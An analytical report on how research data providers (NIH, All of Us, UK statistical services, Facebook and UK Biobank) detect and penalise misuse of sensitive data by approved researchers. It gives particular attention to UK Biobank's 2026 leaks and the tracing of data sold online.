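The mistakes by submitters and NIH still caused trouble for researchers who had done nothing wrong. After the submission that wrongly included 77 people, NIH had 64 approved users destroy their copies and every analysis based on them. In another case, NIH suspended a researcher's access while it made a check that its own committee should have made before approving the request.

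NIH suspended most of the researchers who had broken the rules themselves, but never for more than six months. All 14 could apply again afterwards.

| Suspension | Cases | What the researchers had done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | Emailed unencrypted data to other approved users |
| 2 months | 1 | Put data on a cloud service, which the rules did not then allow; nobody unapproved had access |
| 3 months | 6 | Five went beyond the approved research, and one posted information about participants on a public website |
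| 6 months | 6 | Three published or presented findings too early, two did research that the data's terms of use ruled out, and one put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it |

NIH suspended the three researchers who published or presented too early for twice as long as the one who posted participants' information on a public website. These priorities look odd. The three had broken an embargo, which gives the scientists who collected the data time to publish first, and NIH says that such violations do not affect the protection of participants. A provider that sets its own penalties may punish offences against its partners more heavily than offences against the people it is supposed to protect.

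Researchers who reported their own violations were also suspended. One was suspended for three months after telling NIH that a study had gone beyond the approved request, the same penalty others received for unapproved research. The researcher who used the cloud service reported it within 24 hours and was still suspended for two months. If other researchers read these cases, they might have concluded that it was safer not to report violations.

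### What the 0.1% can mean

The 0.1% is the number of violations NIH learned about divided by the number of requests it approved. Both the numerator and the denominator make the rate look reassuringly low.

An earlier NIH post, *Genomic Data Sharing*, reported 27 violations among nearly 21,000 approved requests from just over 3,300 investigators. That is 0.13% of requests but about 0.8% of investigators, because researchers often make several requests. Some of the violations were NIH's own mistakes.

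The rate of recorded violations in those figures also fell, from 27 in roughly the first 21,000 approved requests to 11 in the next 21,000. Researchers may have become more careful, and NIH had fixed some of its software. But NIH may also have noticed a smaller share of the violations, and there had been less time for violations to occur in the newest projects.

The bigger problem is that some breaches are much easier to notice than others. Of the 18 cases involving users, 11 concerned research outside the approved request or early publication, both of which leave traces in papers, abstracts and progress reports. None of the 18 involved trying to identify a participant, selling data or keeping a copy after a project ended. Perhaps nobody did these things, but a researcher could do them on a private computer without NIH finding out. The table often records that NIH "confirmed" the destruction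 of data, without mentioning any inspection.

The 0.1% does suggest that widespread publication of the data was rare. NIH approved more than 42,000 requests over eleven years and knew of no scandal in which a researcher had sold the data or exposed large numbers of participants, and it would probably have learned of a leak that large. The figure is weak evidence of how many researchers lent data to a colleague or left it on an insecure server.

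### The 2025 audit

In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024, 36 of them involving restricted data. Ten were only failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not consider a data management or security violation. The rest included seven studies outside the approved request, seven security breaches such as compromised servers, and three cases in which unapproved people gained access.

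NIH imposed penalties, including remediation plans and suspensions, in eight of the 40 cases. It imposed none in 21, was still investigating nine in September 2024, and attributed the remaining two to its own error. About a quarter of the 31 finished cases had therefore led to penalties.

According to GAO, NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported a violation themselves and quickly corrected it. This is a more sensible policy than suspending them. NIH found the violations through researchers' own reports, through whistleblowers, and by reading the forms that researchers file when they renew or close a project. A reviewer can compare a form with the approved request and spot a study that the request didn't cover. But the form is unlikely to reveal that a researcher copied the data to an unprotected laptop.

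NIH did not proactively audit whether researchers encrypted the data or restricted physical access to their servers, and checked only when it suspected an incident. Officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the volume of research. In the 2023 fiscal year, NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data and approved nearly 37,000, or around 78%. That is almost as many as dbGaP approved in its first eleven years, though the newer figure covers 21 repositories. A few dozen known violations over six years would be an even lower rate than 0.1%, but the rate would probably also fall if reviewers had less time for each form.

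NIH could have estimated compliance without inspecting every project. If it had checked 300 projects chosen at random and found that all of them encrypted their data, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all projects did not. If it had found 30 that failed to encrypt their data, it would have known that roughly one project in ten did. It would have learned more about compliance from either result than from the 40 cases.

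NIH had resisted this kind of checking before. The inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, reported in *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls* (2019) that NIH did not verify whether foreign researchers had completed security training. NIH agreed to make the training compulsory but did not agree to add controls to verify that researchers had completed it.

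NIH changed its approach in September 2025, when it published a notice requiring repositories to log and audit use and to verify the identity of researchers and institutions. The requirements took full effect on 25 February 2026, and GAO has marked its recommendation on monitoring as implemented. Recorded violations may now rise even if researchers behave better, because logging and audits could detect more of them.

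In June, Michelman (2026) reported in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that researchers were resorting to workarounds. If some of them borrow a colleague's access, the stricter rules will encourage a breach that is hard to detect from logs.

### A three-year ban

NIH imposed its heaviest known penalty on Bryan Pesta, a business professor at Cleveland State University who co-wrote an article claiming that genetics contribute to a racial gap in IQ scores. In May 2021 NIH found that Pesta had used dbGaP data for a purpose not stated in the application, uploaded coded versions of some of it to an unauthorised server, and left the article out of annual progress reports. It barred Pesta from accessing dbGaP data for three years, six times the longest suspension in the earlier table. The university called this the longest such ban in NIH's history, according to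 Duke Law's *Pesta v. Cleveland State University*.

The university then took away Pesta's tenure and job, a much greater loss than access to one database. Pesta sued, alleging retaliation for the article's content. In November 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the university because Pesta lacked evidence that the stated reasons for the dismissal were a pretext (Bloomberg Law, *Professor Loses Appeal Over Firing for Racial IQ Gap Article*, 2025).

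In Quillette's *And Yet It May or May Not Move* (2022), Pesta writes that a critic took concerns about him to two NIH officers. NIH reached a decision about a year and a half after first contacting Pesta, and rejected an appeal in about five weeks. The violations it found were serious, whatever prompted the complaint, but a less controversial paper based on the same misuse might never have attracted one. When a provider relies on complaints, researchers who break the rules are more likely to be caught if their conclusions are controversial.

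### All of Us: keeping the data on a monitored platform

NIH's All of Us programme is collecting health records and genetic samples from more than a million Americans. Researchers analyse the data on a cloud platform instead of receiving files in the usual way. The programme logs their work and conducts random audits, and the platform automatically raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data.

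Under the All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy*, the system shuts down any virtual machine that triggers an alert, and the security team emails the researcher a form asking what they were doing, whether they downloaded anything and what it contained. The team may also ask for the exact database query and check it against the logs. If the amount of data is especially large, the system also disables the researcher's account until the team has reviewed the answers.

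This detects downloads as they happen, whereas detection in dbGaP depends on a form filed once a year. It also gives the team a record against which to test the researcher's explanation. However, printing a large table, running a big query or triggering a long error message can set off a false alarm, even when the researcher has downloaded nothing.

The alerts also depend on size, so they protect large files better than small ones. One person's raw genetic data can take up tens of gigabytes, while a list of diagnoses for a thousand people may take up less space than a photograph. A thief could avoid the alerts by removing health records in small pieces over time.

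Until recently, researchers could also download participants' data from the platform, although its rules forbade this. Auditors found that the system displayed a warning but let researchers proceed if they ticked a box promising to follow the rules (HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025)). The organisation running the platform explained that the system couldn't tell what kind of data a file contained. The auditors did not check whether anyone had downloaded data this way. NIH replied that researchers had to be able to take out their results, and that it had other controls to limit the damage. In April 2026 the inspector general closed the recommendation as implemented.

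The All of Us Research Program's *Data User Code of Conduct* allows the program to post a violator's name and affiliation on a public list, notify other bodies, and seek financial or legal penalties, in addition to revoking their account. A public list could make a short suspension more serious, because other data providers, employers and journals could read it. It could also do lasting damage to someone listed by mistake. Researchers can appeal twice, but the program's *Data User Appeals Policy* keeps the penalty in force during an appeal and sets no deadline for a decision.

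GAO did not break down its 40 violations by repository, so its figures can't show whether the platform reduced breaches.

### Secure rooms for official statistics

Statistical agencies used secure research environments long before All of Us did. In the United States, the Census Bureau and partner universities run Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Researchers must pass a background check and swear an oath of confidentiality, and they work on computers that don't let them copy files out. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) offers accredited researchers a similar service, in secure rooms or through approved remote connections.

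The British service grew up around a planning framework called the Five Safes, which the economist Felix Ritchie developed at ONS in the early 2000s. Tanvi Desai, Ritchie and Richard Welpton set it out in *Five Safes: Designing Data Access for Research* (2016). It divides the decision to grant access into five questions:

| Part | Question | Usual control | How a failure might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
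| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | A panel approves a written proposal | A publication that doesn't match the proposal |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Training, accreditation and a signed or sworn promise | Staff, colleagues or the researchers themselves report it |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | A locked room or controlled connection, with logging | Logs and supervisors |
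| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the data? | Removing names and addresses, or blurring details | Tests in which staff try to identify people |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal someone's information? | An output check on each file | The check itself |

"Safe" is a matter of degree, and an agency can set each part of the framework separately. To give researchers very detailed records, it can tighten controls on the room where they work and check outputs more strictly. To let them work on their own laptops, it can first make the data less detailed. The framework doesn't set an overall level of strictness, and a weak answer to one question may go unnoticed if the others look strong.

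The output check guards against disclosures that an honest researcher may not notice. For example, one table might give the total turnover of ten local firms as £50 million, and another might give the total for nine of them as £42 million. Neither table gives a figure for a single firm, but anyone who subtracts one total from the other learns that the tenth firm had a turnover of £8 million. A checker who compares the new table with earlier ones can stop the new one before it leaves the room.

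Sanctions range from loss of access to prison for unlawful disclosure. The UK Data Service, which runs a secure lab for social-science data, can also suspend a researcher's whole institution. But few published figures show how often agencies use these powers. Neither the Census Bureau nor ONS appears to regularly publish the number of breaches by researchers alongside the number of active projects, as NIH did for dbGaP. Ritchie and others who have managed such services mostly describe mistakes and shortcuts by impatient researchers, with little sign of malice.

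A low leak count would be more reassuring for a secure room than for NIH, because researchers can't take a dataset out of the room unless its controls fail. A researcher working from home can still memorise a figure or photograph the screen, but can't easily copy out a million records. Agencies could also test their output checks by submitting a few deliberately unsafe tables for review.

The US National Center for Education Statistics lent restricted data to universities under licence and reserved the right to inspect the universities without notice. Unlike NIH's forms, such inspections can reveal a missing password or an unlisted user before any data leaks. But they require staff, and the Education Department cut almost all of the centre's staff in March 2025.

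### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's most notorious data leak began with a university researcher, and no secure room or inspection was involved. In 2013 and 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a paid personality quiz in an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect information about users' friends, so the app reached many more people, up to 87 million by Facebook's later estimate.

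Kogan's company passed data to SCL, the group behind the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's rules forbade app developers to sell or transfer the data, but Kogan's own terms, which the app's users accepted, claimed the right to do so. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told British MPs in 2018 that Facebook had not read those terms. Facebook could see from its logs which data the app had requested, but not what Kogan did with it afterwards.

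After *The Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and demanded that everyone who held the data certify its deletion. Kogan signed in June 2016, and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed in April 2017. Facebook did not inspect their computers at the time. It did not suspend Kogan and Cambridge Analytica from its platform until 16 March 2018, the day before *The New York Times* and *The Observer* reported that copies still existed. Facebook then sent in forensic auditors, but the British data regulator soon asked them to leave so that it could conduct its own search.

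The written promises were easy for Facebook to obtain and gave it something to show if anyone asked. But they were not proof that the data was gone, since someone who had broken one set of terms might well break another. An early inspection could have missed hidden copies, but it might at least have found the others.

Most of the money came from Facebook:

| Who | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
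| Facebook | $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 2019 | Breaking a 2012 order on users' privacy |
| Facebook | $100 million to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2019 | Telling investors that misuse of data was only a possibility when it knew of a case |
| Facebook | £500,000 to the British data regulator, 2018 | Failing to protect users' data; Facebook later paid without admitting liability |
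| Facebook's parent, Meta | $725 million to settle a lawsuit by users, 2022 | Sharing users' data with outsiders |
| SCL Elections | £15,000 fine, 2019 | Ignoring an order to give an American professor the data it held on him |
| Kogan and Nix | FTC orders to delete the data and not mislead people about privacy, with no fine, 2019 | Deceiving the app's users |

Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018, saying that the publicity had driven away its customers. Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running British companies for offering potential clients unethical services, not for the Facebook data. Kogan lost access to Facebook.

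Facebook's $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, punished the company for breaking its own promises to users. Such a penalty gives a provider a strong reason to check on recipients. In 2015, though, Facebook could have expected little gain from finding more violations, since each would have embarrassed it again.

Once Facebook started looking, it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers by September 2019. It stressed that many had never gone public and that it had suspended others because their developers didn't answer its questions, so this figure, like NIH's 38, is not a count of abuses.

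One of the banned apps, myPersonality, was another academic project from Cambridge. It had shared data from its personality tests with more than 280 registered people at nearly 150 institutions. In May 2018 *New Scientist* reported that a lecturer had given a username and password for the data to students for a course project, and that the working login had been on GitHub for about four years. Anyone who found it could get the data without registering. Facebook banned the app that August, after its operators refused an audit.

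Facebook sharply restricted the interfaces through which outsiders collected data, which also affected researchers who had broken no terms. The media scholar Axel Bruns called the wider loss of access to platforms the "APIcalypse". In August 2021 Facebook also disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had donated through a browser extension. Facebook suggested that its privacy order from the FTC required this, but an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the claim was inaccurate and that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

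## UK Biobank: tracing and punishing data leaks

When UK Biobank closed its research platform in April 2026, it also shut out researchers who had broken no terms, on a much larger scale than Facebook had. Before that, it had relied on contracts, logs, tracing and takedown notices to control the use of its volunteers' health data. In June its oversight committee published a detailed account of how these measures had worked. None of the AI developers whose models leaked has published a comparable account.

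### Downloads under contract

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened their data to researchers in 2012. An institution signed the use agreement and downloaded a copy of the data that did not include names, addresses or exact dates of birth. It kept the copy on its own computers and had to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. At first each project received only the data it needed to answer a specific question. From 2016 UK Biobank also gave out broader datasets for exploratory work, so a single leaked copy could expose more about each volunteer.

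By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data. UK Biobank supervised them mainly through paperwork. Institutions had to confirm each year that they were following the agreement, and staff checked that publications matched the approved project and that their authors were registered on it. Like NIH's forms, these checks could reveal an unapproved study, but not a copy of the data on an unprotected laptop.

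UK Biobank had allowed some 1,500 institutions to download data before the rules changed in 2024. Roughly 700 institutions have expired agreements and no confirmed deletion, which is nearly half of the 1,500 if all of them are in that group. Some may have deleted the data and ignored the reminders, perhaps because the researcher in charge had moved on. Others that confirmed deletion may still have a forgotten backup, so the number of surviving copies could be higher or lower than 700.

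Others still hold data legitimately. In April 2026, about 1,200 older projects with downloaded data were still running, and the last will end by April 2027. Around 200 institutions also had exemptions from the 2024 rules.

### A platform without an output check

UK Biobank opened a hosted platform to all researchers in 2021, at first mainly because the volunteers' full genetic sequences were too large to send out. In 2024 it made the platform the normal way to use all its data. By August of that year it had marked the data files in thousands of existing project workspaces as non-downloadable.

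Researchers still had to download their results, and the platform couldn't distinguish results from data. If a researcher opened a table of volunteers, converted their weights from kilograms to pounds and saved it as a new file, the platform would treat that file as the researcher's own work and allow the download. The rules and the compulsory training forbade this, but nobody inspected files before they left. The company running the platform reported unusual downloads only after they had happened.

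In March 2026, before the listings appeared, the campaign group medConfidential wrote that UK Biobank seemed to be running a secure research environment without output checks (*Annex 4 UK Biobank*, 2026). *Trust without safeguards*, an article published by the BMJ Group, later called UK Biobank an outlier among British data services. It argued that researchers are not experts in what their results might disclose, so someone else should review files before release.

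UK Biobank defended its lack of checks on the files researchers took out by estimating that checking them by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It was planning an automated system instead. But in 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, not to put family doctors' records on the platform until output checks were in place. It had therefore accepted that those records needed checks, while researchers could still take out files based on hospital diagnoses without any.

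### Data posted with code

Before the listings, the best-known leaks were mostly accidents. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and many researchers post it on GitHub. Some common file types store results next to the code, so a researcher who displayed a few rows of data while working may publish those rows too. Deleting the rows later does not fully remove them, because a repository (an online project folder) normally keeps earlier versions of its files.

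In 2022, UK Biobank found its first case of a researcher posting data online. It had the researcher remove the data and reminded everyone of the rules. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told volunteers in March that a small proportion of researchers had posted data unintentionally. He also said there had been no "hack or data breach" of UK Biobank. This was true in the sense that nobody had broken into its computers, but approved researchers had still put volunteers' records online.

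By 23 April 2026, UK Biobank had sent GitHub 110 takedown notices, aimed at 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. About a quarter of the files contained genetic data. These figures come from *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, which Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, published under the username Cynddl.

The number of UK Biobank's 20,000 or so researchers who broke the rules could be higher or lower than 170. Rocher believes that UK Biobank sends notices only as a last resort, to GitHub users it can't identify, who probably never had approved access. Some of the 170 users may therefore have copied the data from somebody else. The count also leaves out researchers who removed their files when asked, and leaks on other sites. The notices had limited effect. Rocher knew of about 30 repositories that UK Biobank had asked GitHub to delete but that were still available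 elsewhere.

UK Biobank and its critics disagree about how much harm such leaks can do. In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial for the medical journal BMJ, Rocher and Morley accused UK Biobank of playing down the danger. One file on GitHub contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 volunteers. *The Guardian* had picked out one volunteer's record using two facts about her. Rocher and Morley argued that removing names does not make records anonymous, because ordinary details such as age and medical history often make a record unique.

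Collins replied that the woman had given *The Guardian* those facts herself, and that in 14 years UK Biobank had seen no evidence of anyone identifying a volunteer against their will. The first point is fair, but many people have friends, employers or ex-partners who know when they had an operation. The lack of evidence, like a low count of violations, may only mean that cases go unreported, because someone who recognised a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The oversight committee later acknowledged a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended commissioning outside research.

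Rocher and Morley also feared that volunteers would lose trust and withdraw. By 22 May, a month after news of the Chinese listings, only 158 had confirmed their withdrawal, about 1 in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact.

### From an anonymous tip to a project

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but this monitoring had not picked up any of the listings. An independent expert hired by the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip.

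Over the next three days, staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most listings offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, including one advertised as covering all 500,000.

UK Biobank could not tell from the advertisements where the data had come from, so it needed samples. Its staff posed as buyers and got screenshots from one seller. In another case its monitoring company obtained an extract.

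To trace the samples, UK Biobank used the fact that it gives each volunteer a different number in each project. With invented numbers, its records might look like this:

| Volunteer | Number in project A | Number in project B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2417702 | 5830196 |
| Ben | 6093318 | 1472250 |

If a seller's screenshot shows Anna's health data next to the number 5830196, the data came from project B. A few rows are enough to identify the project. Suppose UK Biobank assigns seven-digit numbers at random. There are 9 million possible numbers and each project uses 500,000, so a number from one project has a 1 in 18 chance of also existing in another. The chance that ten numbers would all exist in a particular wrong project is about 1 in 3.6 trillion. Across 4,000 projects, the chance that all ten would exist in any wrong project is about 1 in 900 million. The health data attached to each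 number provide a further check.

The numbers make a leaked dataset traceable, as a fingerprint does for a copy of a model's weights, without making the data less accurate. They are easier to remove than a fingerprint, because a seller can delete the column or renumber the rows and the data will be just as useful to a buyer. These sellers apparently did neither. Like a fingerprint, the numbers don't identify the person who leaked the data, only the project, which may involve several institutions and many researchers.

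After the story became public, a second anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. The committee described the four cases as they stood in June:

| What was on offer | Where the samples led | Explanation UK Biobank received | Action by UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 volunteers | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login | Banned the hospital |
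| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of data | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and partners | None for the screenshot | Banned the first two hospitals and wrote to the others |
| Health records, with few details in the listing | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account | Banned the hospital |
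| MUMDATA's training materials | Screenshot: Soochow University. Dataset: no project that UK Biobank could confirm | None reported by June | Told the university to have the data removed and explain |

### Borrowed logins and incomplete logs

In the Second Xiangya and Tongji cases, UK Biobank learned what had happened from the researchers in charge of the projects. Their accounts are plausible, since people do share passwords, but also convenient, because the researchers blamed a junior person who wasn't on the project and left open whether the registered colleague knew. Tongji Hospital said it had inspected the employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data, but UK Biobank could not independently confirm this.

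The platform's audit logs could be used to test part of these stories, since they might show whether the borrowed account exported a large file shortly before the listing appeared and whether the login came from the hospital's network. UK Biobank obtained backup logs going back to mid-2024 and began to review them, but the committee warned that they might be incomplete. Even complete logs would record the activity under the registered researcher's name, whoever was using the account. The platform had introduced multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second form of identification, but it can't stop an account holder from sharing the code.

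The logs may also be the best evidence of whether the data came from the platform. UK Biobank believes that in all three Xianyu cases someone altered the data on the platform and exported them as if they were results. But the Second Xiangya project had been running for years and also held data downloaded under the old rules, so the leaked data could instead have been a copy of an old file. The difference matters because an output check would have stopped an export from the platform but done nothing about a file already on a hospital computer.

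### Two hospitals and the wrong dataset

The evidence was weakest in the case of the protein code. The numbers in the seller's screenshot matched the project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with China-Japan Union Hospital. When UK Biobank wrote to the hospitals, the researcher in charge at Chao-Yang contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and reported that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy and confirmed this. The dataset had gone to a different project, run by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital with three other institutions.

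UK Biobank nevertheless banned Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. It had some reason to, because the numbers in the screenshot did come from their project and nobody could explain how the seller had got them. Someone on the project might have leaked data, or shown a few rows in a presentation that the seller then copied. Those would be very different offences, and the screenshot alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The committee reported no ban on the Shanghai hospital, whose project had received the whole dataset.

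The committee wrote that UK Biobank might revisit the two bans when the investigation ended, so in practice they work like suspensions, which would be a reasonable response to unexplained evidence. But a minister had already named both hospitals, along with Second Xiangya, in the House of Lords, and UK Biobank can't undo that publicity as easily as it can reopen an account. UK Biobank then told volunteers that it had banned the "individuals and the academic institutions responsible", although in this case it had not established who was responsible.

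### Was anything sold?

UK Biobank and its committee believe that nobody bought the data in these listings, which Alibaba took down quickly. That is hard to verify because sellers used Xianyu only to advertise. They delivered files by other means, including an online storage service, so a buyer could have paid and received the data without leaving a record on Xianyu. Sellers also gave out samples. The monitoring company got five datasets: four were free public statistics, but the fifth contained real volunteers' records. The researcher at Chao-Yang also obtained a dataset. If people investigating the sale could obtain data, others could have too.

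### Who paid for the leak

The oversight committee called the listings a serious breach of the use agreement and apologised because UK Biobank had "not moved quickly enough" to police researchers. By June UK Biobank had banned four hospitals. Second Xiangya had to confirm that the project had deleted its data, and UK Biobank planned to make the hospital close its other projects. The hospital belongs to Central South University, which has UK Biobank projects of its own. UK Biobank asked the university for assurances instead of banning it, which spared colleagues unconnected with the hospital's project.

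The people said to have taken the data probably lost less. A temporary employee and an unregistered postgraduate had no approved access to lose, though the hospitals may have punished them privately. The data regulator's criminal inquiry, which reached UK Biobank on 29 April, could lead only to a fine, and the suspects are presumably in China. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Louise Thomas, who uses UK Biobank's scans to study metabolism, asked what legal action would follow and suggested that the institutions should pay for the new output checks. UK Biobank has not announced a lawsuit.

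The closure affected by far the most people. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone, stopped analyses that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers. It expected to reopen in early May. Collins told volunteers that day that he planned to limit the size of files researchers could take out and to monitor exports daily. Small files could have escaped a size limit, just as they can escape All of Us's alerts. After its investigation, the committee insisted on output checks instead, and the closure continued.

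Researchers told UK Biobank that they were missing thesis deadlines and funding milestones. UK Biobank paid for their data storage during the closure and later promised six-month extensions. If only one in ten of the people emailed lost a month's work, the total would be about 238 years of work, roughly equal to 80 staff checking files for three years. UK Biobank had avoided manual checks because they were expensive, but a long closure may have cost its users more.

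UK Biobank gives institutions 24 hours to report an incident, but it took three days to inform the data regulator, a week to inform its full board and nine days to tell volunteers. NHS England had already found in an audit that UK Biobank's documents did not mention its duty to report security incidents to NHS England immediately. UK Biobank has since set up a standing board committee, which should hear of serious incidents within a day.

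### What replaced trust

UK Biobank now has controls that don't depend on researchers keeping their promises. Some came before the listings, in response to the leaks on GitHub. Under its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, automated tools search GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day. A quick scan looks for volunteers' numbers in every version of every file, including deleted ones. An AI system then reads the suspicious repositories to judge whether the data are real, and people check its findings. UK Biobank says it identifies cases within 24 hours.

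This should greatly improve detection of accidental leaks on the sites it searches. It won't find data in private folders or on a marketplace such as Xianyu. The quick scan may also miss data if someone has renumbered the volunteers.

Researchers also had to declare all their public code accounts by 30 April 2026. UK Biobank can now connect an upload to a person without waiting for a reply to a takedown notice, unless the researcher has hidden the account. Since the same date, researchers have had to run a checking tool on their code before posting it. UK Biobank threatens those who break the policy with permanent bans and their institutions with legal action.

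In 2022 the researcher who posted data simply removed them. Researchers who now discover an old mistake risk a permanent ban if they report it, but if they quietly delete the file, UK Biobank won't know that others could have copied it. The daily search makes hiding a mistake riskier. UK Biobank could further reduce the temptation to do so by promising lighter treatment to researchers who report themselves, as NIH seems to have done in practice.

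Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that only researchers and institutions with up-to-date training, annual reports and data deletions would regain access. This may be the strongest new sanction. An institution that ignored reminders about a finished project for years now has a reason to answer, because its current projects depend on doing so. But innocent colleagues may have to wait while their university tracks down a retired professor, and the condition gives UK Biobank no leverage over institutions that no longer want its data.

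The confirmations will be no better proof of deletion than the ones Facebook collected. The committee plans to concentrate its audit on the riskiest cases and believes the use agreement allows this. Institutions that signed the 2022 text might object, because its audit clause is narrow. When the committee reported, Rocher pointed out that no audit can recover the copies already circulating online.

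### Checking what leaves the platform

UK Biobank plans to start with manual output checks, which can handle only a limited number of files, and to add an automated system in 2027. Software would hold each file while an AI-based system decided whether it contained volunteers' records, and people would review the difficult cases. The committee wrote that such a leak "should no longer be possible" once the checks are running.

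A check would stop someone from exporting a lightly altered table, which is how UK Biobank thinks the listed data got out, but it may miss records hidden inside a file that looks like ordinary results. AI models pose a harder problem, which the committee raised. A model trained on volunteers' records may memorise some of them, so a researcher who exports the weights may also export data that someone else could later extract with the right prompts, and a checker can't detect this by opening the file.

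Rocher recommends going further and copying OpenSAFELY, a British system in which researchers send their code to the data and never handle individual records. Someone using a borrowed login could then steal much less. Thomas objected even to UK Biobank's milder restrictions. She said researchers who develop new ways to analyse scans have to work directly with the images, and their models can take months to run, which isn't practical on the platform. John Danesh, an epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, warned that discoveries could be delayed. Both have an interest in easy access, but the objection about scans is specific, and UK Biobank had recognised it by granting exemptions. Those exemptions still leave copies outside the platform, where output checks don't apply.

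The government responded with general guidance for organisations that hold genetic data, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July. The guidance centres on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank had said that it followed the Five Safes even while it had no output checks. For "safe outputs" it relied on reviewing researchers' publications, but any data in their files had already left by then.

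### Reopening

UK Biobank planned to reopen its research platform in stages from September 2026, at first without letting researchers download anything, even their results. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* said that, besides researchers' own compliance, reopening required outside experts to confirm the platform's security and the bodies that supply health records to give their approval. In mid-September researchers were still asking when they could regain access. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the other approvals, as the Chinese news organisation Caixin noted on 13 November in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

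By then the closure had lasted more than six months. The University of Manchester has since invited its researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they will be able to export from the platform (University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026)). The invitation doesn't include a date for restoring their access.

Caixin also reported that UK Biobank would check researchers' and institutions' identities and qualifications more thoroughly and strengthen its penalties. UK Biobank has announced no institutional bans beyond the four hospitals, and has not published how many people lost access for posting data on GitHub. It has also disclosed little about earlier penalties. It has said that it once sanctioned Yale University, but medConfidential's *Biobank’s (April) Breach in Context* found no project on UK Biobank's public list that had obviously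 been closed for breaking the rules. Researchers can see how NIH punished past violations in its old case summaries, but UK Biobank has published no equivalent.
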